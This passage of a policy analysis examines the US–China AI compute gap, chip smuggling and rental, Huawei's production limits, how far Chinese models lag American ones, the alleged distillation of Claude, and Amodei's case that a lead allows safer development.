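| RAND | total compute | May 2025 | 6 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk | compute China can use, including smuggled and rented chips | spring 2026 | at most 6 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | compute that ended up in each country since 2022 | October 2026 | 7 to 1 |
| Parrack | total compute | October 2026 | 9 to 1 |
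| Anthropic | projected compute if the US tightens its controls | May 2026 | 11 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | compute that companies own, without smuggled or rented chips | end of 2025 | about 14 to 1 |

Parrack's 9 to 1 describes the present. Anthropic's 11 to 1, which it attributes to "one study" without naming it, describes a future with stricter controls. By ChinaTalk's numbers, if China had only the chips on its own territory, about 1.8 million H100 equivalents, and the US could use all the rest, the ratio would be about 10 to 1. Parrack's figure is therefore plausible if it leaves out most of the chips that China rents. Getting from ChinaTalk's 6 to 1 to Anthropic's 11 to 1 would take very effective enforcement, because China would have to lose about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, or roughly four-fifths of everything it smuggles and rents.

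All the Chinese figures may be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treated its count of Chinese AI systems as a lower bound because it included only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

The ratio can also change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's chips make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. So China's share depends mainly on what it has bought or made recently, and its large legal purchases of 2023 and 2024 matter less each year.

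CSIS argued that national totals can mislead, since what matters is whether China can concentrate enough of its compute. So far its largest sites look small. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of them, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and expected it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

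### How many chips does China have?

ChinaTalk's count is the most detailed. It adds up four sources of compute and gives each a range that its author considered 90% likely to contain the true figure.

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
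| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The legal purchases came to nearly 2 million chips, but they add up to little computing power because three-quarters of them were H20s. Together with about 2.4 million Chinese chips and several hundred thousand smuggled ones, they brought the total in China to nearly 5 million AI chips, close to CSIS's figure of 4.6 million.

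A second ChinaTalk analyst, working separately, also arrived at about 2.8 million by estimating the compute that China's AI companies would need to train and run their models. The agreement is reassuring, although the first analyst expected the original count to be right only to within a factor of ten. One reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but it equals only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations.

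China's total was probably higher by December 2026. Huawei's expected output for the year would raise it to about 3.7 million H100 equivalents, not counting chips from other Chinese manufacturers or any newly smuggled, rented or licensed chips. Google alone had about 5 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### What can Huawei make?

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia that year and 2% as much in 2027. The figures match those in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire multiplied the performance of the chips on each company's published roadmap by an estimate of how many it would make. The 4% and 2% come from his high case, in which Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. His middle case has half as many chips, which gives Huawei under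 3% in 2026 and about 1% in 2027.

Anthropic thus quoted the figures more favourable to Huawei, which turned out to be sensible. McGuire's high case assumed 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate he had found. In September 2026 Epoch AI also put the 2025 figure at 800,000. For 2026 it expected 1.5 million Huawei chips, halfway between McGuire's two cases, and 5.9 million from Nvidia. In computing power, Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia's total. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, that figure would reach only 6%.

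Part of the gap comes from lithography. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Huawei could compensate with larger pieces of silicon, called dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of a factory's dies are good at the size of a phone processor, only 12% would be good at the size of a large AI chip. This probably explains why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while its predecessor used two of about 665. The new chip performs about half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

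High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of it before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for 1–2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expected Huawei to use up this stock in 2026. It estimated that only about 240,000 of the year's 1.5 million chips would contain Chinese HBM, while 750,000 would use a slower type of memory that suits fewer tasks. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

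Huawei's earlier output also depended on foreign factories. TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, some of which Huawei bought through a shell company. The leading Ascend chip of 2025 contained South Korean memory. ChinaTalk's figure of 904,000 H100 equivalents from Chinese companies therefore includes many chips with parts that the controls should have stopped.

Estimates of Huawei's production vary widely. For 2025, McGuire listed a Commerce Department estimate of 200,000 chips and an estimate of 300,000–400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to be able to make millions of chips in a year and then run short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The estimates differ partly because some count dies and others count finished chips, and a die without memory is not a usable AI chip.

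Futurum's *Escape Velocity* places Chinese memory one generation behind South Korea's, while Epoch AI places it two behind. But a company that can make a recent type of memory may still make little of it. Epoch AI assumes that China's leading memory maker, CXMT, will more than triple its HBM production capacity between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, down from 73 times. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory would grow much larger, so the total computing power of its chips would still be about 100 times that of the chips Huawei makes with Chinese memory.

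Other forecasts sound much better for China because they measure market share. Bernstein Research projects that domestic chips will supply 55% of the Chinese market in 2027 and that production capacity will exceed demand by 2028, Forkast reports. This forecast and Epoch AI's could both be right, because if Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, Huawei can win most of a market that is small by American standards.

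### How much does China smuggle?

Smuggling is hard to measure because successful smugglers leave few records. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from under 20,000 to almost 800,000. It relied largely on reporters' interviews with Chinese dealers, one of whom reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total smuggled through 2025 in two ways. The first began with cases in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone missing or been diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Adjusting for undetected cases, based on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The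 combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. In the $2.5 billion Supermicro case, which Epoch AI put at about 80,000 chips, the servers allegedly went through a front company. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but the only amount it specifies is $510 million worth in April and May 2025. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres, and nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went.

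A single discovery can change these estimates considerably. News of the Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents.

Trade records give some independent evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggled chips would explain the difference, though some may be the same chips that appear in the criminal cases. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, also found public contracts in which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

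The evidence about DeepSeek is thinner. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips banned from sale to China, but does not say how many chips DeepSeek used or how it got them. Local media also linked DeepSeek to the Singapore server case Anthropic cited in 2025. Singapore's government said only that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and that it did not know their final destination, as Fortune (2025) reported.

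### How much does China rent?

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* put the possible range at 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. The upper figure would be possible if Chinese customers rented much of the capacity that American AI companies don't use, so it is a ceiling rather than a likely value. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

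Some individual cases are clearer. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in South-East Asia, and ChinaTalk's largest item was a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* describes a smaller case. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Together they carried 80 terabytes of training data for about 300 servers their employer had rented. At the usual eight chips per server, those servers would hold about 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used for V3.

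ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use distant data centres for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. This is unconvincing, because the chips in a training cluster need fast links to each other but not to the engineers, who can deliver the data in advance. A reader objected similarly and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. Alibaba's and ByteDance's practice also counts against ChinaTalk's view. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 is too recent to have affected any of these estimates.

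### Was Amodei right about the chips?

Amodei expected $10 billion of chips to be hard to hide, let alone $100 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents equals about 466,000 actual chips. In the larger cases it collected, chips cost roughly $25,000–34,000 each before the smugglers' markup. At those prices, China smuggled in $12–16 billion of chips in two years. The total has probably passed $10 billion, although the low end of Epoch AI's range would be only about $5 billion.

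Amodei's claim holds up better for a single operation. The largest alleged scheme was worth $2.5 billion, and prosecutors found it. But many smugglers working separately can together move more than any one of them could hide, and Amodei did not account for this in his comparison. Nothing suggests smuggling on the scale of $100 billion. He also thought a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle, and Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled is less than half that.

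Amodei also claimed that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. China now has millions, whether we count the chips on its territory (nearly 5 million, according to ChinaTalk) or H100 equivalents including those it rents (2.8 million). But the controls were not well enforced in Amodei's sense, because about 1.5 million of the chips were H20s, which he had wanted to ban but Nvidia could sell legally.

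He also meant millions of chips for building one extremely capable AI system, while China's are spread across many companies, several chip designs and at least two countries. His prediction that DeepSeek would fall further behind in chip numbers is hard to check, because nobody has published a reliable count of its chips since then. However, Epoch AI found that China's share of the world's AI compute had fallen over time. His forecast of a growing American advantage has been more accurate than his suggestion that China might not get millions of chips.

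### Do the controls help Huawei?

Sales figures support the objection that controls on Nvidia's chips speed up the growth of China's own chip industry by sending customers to Huawei. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, roughly what Chinese companies spent on H20s in 2024. Analysts it cited said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%. In May 2026 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei.

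Anthropic's reply, that Beijing's chip programmes are older than the controls, doesn't explain why private companies moved their orders. Customers can also help Huawei improve its products, because AI companies that push a chip to its limits expose faults that its maker can fix. This is how Nvidia's software became so good. Epoch AI thinks that Chinese companies could do the same for Huawei, and that the shortage of compute gives them a strong reason to try. For now the process has barely started. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a training run, and went back to Nvidia.

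IFP, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, gives a stronger answer than Anthropic does. It argues that Huawei cannot make enough chips for its existing customers, so extra demand does little to help the company. It also expects Beijing to create demand for Chinese chips whatever the US allows, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. China's restrictions on H20 imports after the US had agreed to resume sales fit this view.

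The answer depends on the controls on chipmaking machines, because without them Huawei could use its new revenue to expand much faster. Huawei plans to stack layers of transistors, which would let it fit more into the same area without better lithography, and the controls do not cover many of the machines it needs to do so. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei does not expect to use the method in its AI chips until 2030. Epoch AI calculates that, under an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100 equivalents that year, or 12–18% of what Nvidia will make in 2028.

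The objection is therefore weak for the period that Amodei and Anthropic care about most, up to 2028, and considerably stronger for the 2030s.

### What would China have without the controls?

None of these counts can show how much of the gap the controls caused. That would require knowing how many chips China would have bought without the controls, and the possible answers vary widely.

McGuire provides a starting point. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China. If Chinese customers still received that share of Nvidia's computing power, they would get about 4.6–5.8 million H100 equivalents in 2026. This is five to seven times Huawei's expected output for the year, and more than all the compute ChinaTalk estimates China could use. On this calculation, the controls greatly reduce China's computing power.

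But Chinese companies might not have bought that many. That would be roughly 1.2–1.5 million chips, costing $47–59 billion at about $40,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. McGuire reports that American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones, and argues that the Chinese companies spend little because they can't get the chips. They may also have less money to spend, as Anthropic itself says, and the spending figures fit both explanations.

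Part of the drop in legal chip imports after July 2025 came from China's own restrictions on the H20 rather than from American policy. McGuire thinks Beijing was probably bargaining for better chips. If so, looser American controls might have ended the restrictions, but they might have made little difference if Beijing mainly wanted to protect Huawei.

The best evidence that the controls matter is how buyers responded when the rules changed. Chinese companies bought H800s while those were legal, then about 1.5 million H20s. After the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips within about three months. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that access to compute was still its main constraint. Companies that pay smugglers' prices and fly hard drives to Malaysia clearly want more chips than they can legally buy at home, but this doesn't show how many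 more they would buy if they could.

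## How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese companies are much closer to the frontier in model quality than in compute. In January 2025, Amodei described DeepSeek's V3 as close to American models that were 7–10 months older. In mid-2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind by most measurements of overall ability. The gap has therefore shrunk somewhat since V3, but not clearly since R1, which came out four months after OpenAI's o1 and scored close to it, though only on mathematics and programming.

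The gap widened again later in 2025. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the end of 2025, leading Chinese models scored about 145 on it. Google's and OpenAI's best models had reached that level about eight months earlier, in March and April. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

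### How to measure a gap in months

The usual method is to take a Chinese model's score, find the American model that first reached it, and count the months between the two releases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this with a technique from school testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

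p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts θ to a scale on which 400 points mean a tenfold difference in the odds of success. In its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and V4 Pro at 800. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

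The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. CAISI committed to its own set in advance and included tests that developers cannot see. On one of these, PortBench, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Their scores were closer on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, at 74% and 79%. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, were 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones.

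A model can score higher on a public test because its developers deliberately trained it for the test or because the questions leaked into its training data. This can happen with American models too, but the gap is larger on private tests, which suggests that it raises the downloadable models' public scores more.

Government tests have biases of their own. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also runs the export controls. CAISI gives cyber tasks, which Chinese models are weak at, a fifth of the weight in its overall score. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that its setup probably slightly underestimates downloadable models, because the institute did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. Its results are still close to CAISI's. It put two Chinese models, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, 4–7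 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6–10 months for the downloadable models it tested through most of 2025.

Some widely quoted figures measure the gap in scores instead of time. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. Such percentages shrink automatically as models approach full marks, so an average over many easy tests will show almost no gap. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack,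 they scored 21% and 57%.

Most comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, selected partners got it in April, and the public got a similar model, Fable 5, only in June. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) argues that American companies spend longer on safety testing. If so, release dates make the American lead look shorter than it is. Benchmark scores also make it look shorter if Chinese companies train for benchmarks more than American companies do.

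scaling01, a pseudonymous blogger, also distinguishes between looking backward and looking forward. The backward-looking gap is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. The forward-looking gap is how long China will take to match the best American model of today. The two are equal if both sides improve steadily, but after a sudden American advance the forward-looking gap is longer.

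Anthropic uses both measures without saying so. Its estimate that American models were "at least several months ahead" appears to be backward-looking, while its target of 12–24 months is forward-looking, since China would match the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. Part of the difference between the two figures therefore comes from the method. Based on the trend in Chinese models, scaling01 projected that China would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. That is already close to the lower end of Anthropic's target, although the projection depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

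### Kimi K3

The strongest challenge to the idea of an American lead came on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. Moonshot published results for 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. All three American models had come out in the two months before K3.

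Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release had "reset the AI race overnight". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

K3 led one popular ranking, Arena's comparison of how well models build the visible parts of websites, in which users choose which of two models' answers they prefer. K3 scored 1,679 and Fable 5 scored 1,631, according to The Decoder. If Arena's scores work like chess ratings, a 48-point lead means users would prefer K3 about 57% of the time. Such rankings measure what people like, which matters commercially, but users mostly judge short tasks by their results on screen. K3 was far behind on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems,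 where it solved about 39% and some American models solved close to 90%.

Moonshot's own list of benchmarks also favoured K3. scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cyber skills or advanced mathematics. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks and somewhat weakened its general ability by doing so. He called the model brittle but did not dispute its strong scores. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but the government tests support his view.

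*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 was never able to run any code it wanted, the most serious result, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 did complete the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, which only a few American models had done before.

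For overall ability, scaling01 calculated a preliminary Epoch index score for K3 that falls between those of two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. The gap was only about 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to short programming tasks and agentic work. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the gap was six months, and at least four, and added in *On Kimi K3* that AI now progresses more in a month than it used to.

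| Source | Chinese model | What was compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | overall ability | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | overall ability | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | cyber skills | 4 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | cyber skills | 4–7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | estimated Epoch index | 4–5 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 |
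| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3, July 2026 | personal judgment | about 6 |

The best estimate is that K3 is about five months behind overall, with near parity in some kinds of programming and a larger gap in hacking and advanced mathematics. There is less evidence for later months. On 23 November the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.4. Z.ai says the model performs as well as models three to four times its size, but developers' claims have been the least reliable guide to the gap.

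### How much do Chinese companies gain from distillation?

Apart from talent and access to American chips, Anthropic's main explanation for the small gap is distillation. In February 2026, it accused Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to SQ Magazine. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on programming and on agent work, in which a model uses software tools to complete long tasks. DeepSeek's requests covered reasoning, politically safe answers to sensitive questions, and grading for reinforcement learning. In grading, Claude scores the Chinese model's answers, so a developer can use Claude's scores to train a model without copying Claude's text.

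According to TechInformed, Anthropic linked some requests to Moonshot because their metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's collection while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers rarely move so much traffic so quickly, so this is good evidence of systematic collection. But outsiders cannot inspect the account records, and Anthropic was lobbying for action against distillation at the time.

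If Anthropic's later figures are right, the practice continued after the accusation. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic, in a letter to leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June 2026. That is more than the other three companies combined. In July, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) described allegations that Moonshot had also drawn on American models for K3 and had used export-controlled Nvidia chips.

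These numbers measure how much text the companies collected, not how much ability they gained. If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, a figure assumed here for illustration, 16 million of them would total 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3, so distillation on this scale cannot replace pretraining.

But a small amount of good data can matter greatly in the later stages of training. DeepSeek showed this in its R1 paper when it trained a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The model solved 73% of the problems from a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning, it solved 47%, and the training took much more compute than copying from R1.

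MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are many times the 800,000 that DeepSeek needed. The 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of that 800,000. DeepSeek also had R1's complete chains of reasoning, which American companies generally hide from users. So distillation could have helped MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba substantially, but the exchanges that Anthropic detected probably explain little of DeepSeek's progress.

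The amount each company collected also does not closely match the quality of its models. MiniMax collected the most of the three companies Anthropic named in February, but the Chinese models that stood out in evaluations over the following months came from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. Anthropic did not accuse Z.ai in February, although Z.ai may have used other American models or avoided detection.

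The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why K3 is so weak at exploiting software flaws. American companies block many requests for such attacks, so a Chinese company cannot easily collect good examples from their models. This is plausible, but K3 is also weak at advanced mathematics, and no safeguard stops American models from answering mathematics questions. Routine work may simply be easier to imitate than the hardest reasoning.

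scaling01 looked for the effect in the timing of progress. Since August to October 2025, Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. Distillation could be the reason, but so could training aimed at the tests in that index, or the fact that a follower knows which approaches work. scaling01 did not consider the estimate particularly good.

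Anthropic also cites people in China. A former ByteDance researcher described distillation as a shortcut that spares companies from building their own sources of training data, and an article in a state-owned outlet called it a "back door" that Chinese companies depend on. These statements support the view that distillation is common and useful, but they don't quantify how much it helps. Epoch AI has made one of the few estimates, a low-confidence guess that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times". If "several" means three, distillation saves a Chinese company between six and ten months, depending on how fast training costs are falling.

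### Why does a tenfold compute gap produce a gap of months?

If the US has about ten times China's compute, the model gap looks surprisingly small. How surprising it is depends on which compute ratio matters and how quickly costs fall. The ratio between a leading American company and its Chinese counterpart is only about 3.5 to 1 by Parrack's estimate, and the national ratio is closer to 6 to 1 if it includes smuggled and rented chips. Amodei assumed that the cost of a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, but a more recent estimate is tenfold. The delays in months would be:

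| American compute advantage | If costs fall fourfold a year | If costs fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 20 | 12 |
| 6 to 1 | 16 | 9 |
| 3.5 to 1 | 11 | 6.5 |

A company ratio of 3.5 to 1 and fast-falling costs would largely explain the measured gap of four to eight months. But the table's figures also depend on the assumption that Chinese companies learn of each improvement as soon as American ones do. If American companies keep some improvements secret, something else must be shortening the gap.

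Supporters of controls can argue that the effect is only delayed, because Chinese companies kept using the chips they had bought legally. The gap should then widen as those purchases matter less, as Amodei predicted in January 2025. The backward-looking gap was no wider when K3 came out eighteen months later, which counts against his prediction. The forward-looking projection for Mythos Preview is more favourable to it, but is based on a single American advance.

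Chinese companies would probably prefer to attribute their progress to talent, and Anthropic partly agrees, crediting them with "world-class talent". CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which would be unlikely if its developer had imitated answers without understanding how to build efficient models. Still, talent alone cannot explain why Chinese companies would smuggle chips and open thousands of fake accounts.

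Extra compute may also bring less advantage than Anthropic believes. Google alone owns more compute than ChinaTalk's estimate of what all of China could use. Yet in July 2026, scaling01 found Google's models behind the best Chinese ones on the Artificial Analysis index. Google uses many of its chips for search, video and cloud customers, so this comparison doesn't isolate training compute. Still, it suggests that a company can have far more chips than its rivals without having better models, and that national compute totals predict model quality poorly.

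These explanations predict different outcomes when Chinese companies lose access to rented chips or to American models. The companies began losing both in the autumn of 2026, so it should eventually be possible to tell which explanation fits better.

### What happens when China loses rented chips?

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The article was published a week after the remote-access rule took effect.

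If halving the number of chips doubles training time, a doubled interval between releases means that Moonshot gets about half of its training compute abroad. If releases came half as often but each brought as much progress as before, Moonshot would fall another six months behind each year. Starting from a gap of about five months, it would be nearly a year behind by the end of 2027. If it used the longer interval to make larger improvements, the gap would grow more slowly.

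Moonshot may not lose everything, however, since the rule exempts smaller groups of chips and BIS may grant some licences. The company also has reasons to exaggerate the effect, such as persuading Beijing to help it. But American restrictions seem to have affected demand already, since data centres in Asia have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

The same report contains some of the most direct evidence so far that blocking distillation slows a Chinese company. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also reported that the two restrictions were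 affecting Chinese developers at the same time.

Because the restrictions coincide, a wider gap in 2027 would not by itself show which one caused it. Comparing Chinese companies with one another on private tests that none of them can train for would help identify the cause. If companies that rented most of their chips abroad fall behind while those with good domestic supplies keep pace, compute mattered most. If companies with plenty of chips slow down as American developers block their accounts, distillation mattered more. If neither group falls behind, talent or weak returns to compute would better explain how Chinese models keep up, and the case for controls would be much weaker. Data centres have until mid-February 2027 to get licences and a new model takes months to train, so clear results are unlikely before the second half of that year.

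### Has the unipolar forecast come true?

So far, a unipolar world has not emerged. In 2026 the US and China both have companies that build models near the frontier, and China's models are months behind. This looks more like Amodei's bipolar world. He also feared that China would pull ahead, but there is no sign of that in overall ability.

However, the forecast has not been fully tested, because it concerned a level of AI that no company has yet reached and assumed better-enforced controls than the US has had. Amodei can fairly say that governments did not follow his advice, but this also makes his claim hard to refute, since he could always blame a close race on gaps in enforcement.

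AI has come closest to a unipolar world in cyber skills. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and in July the best Chinese model tested still could not build the complete browser attacks that leading American models often could. Among the models tested, only American ones had this ability for at least three months, and it has obvious military uses. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview's overall ability between the end of 2026 and June 2027.

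## Does a lead make AI development safer?

A lead of about five months may not give the US much power over China, but Amodei also wants a lead because he thinks it would let American companies build AI more carefully. He explained this in February 2025, when ChinaTalk asked how he had come to support export controls after he and others in the AI safety community had warned for years about the dangers of a race.

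### The case for a buffer

Amodei replied that a close race was what worried him. If the US and China were "neck and neck at every stage", both would have strong economic and military reasons to push ahead, and nothing would hold either of them back. He said it was "absolutely correct" that China would overtake a country that slowed itself down, which is the usual argument against American safety laws.

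A lead would give the US more choice. In Amodei's example, a US that was two years ahead could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front. The US could get such a lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, but speeding up uses the time that the lead was meant to provide. Amodei favoured export controls because he thought they could partly avoid this trade-off, but he expected the US to need some acceleration too and said that real trade-offs remained. He presented all this as a guess and said it might turn out to be futile.

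He worried less about races between American companies than about one between the US and China, because a single law can bind all the companies but no authority can bind both countries. He thought treaties might make things 10% safer, and that only compelling evidence that AI threatened every country would persuade both to slow down.

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic also argues for a lead because the countries in front can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. This benefit is separate from being able to slow down, since a leader could write strict rules without slowing its own development, and other countries might not copy the rules of a leader that did slow down.

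In his argument about time, Amodei claims that a close race makes developers take more risks and that a developer with a comfortable lead would take fewer. The second claim needs its own evidence, because a leader can also use its lead to get further ahead.

### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of the first step is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that predates Anthropic. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

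A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team then wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team:

s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

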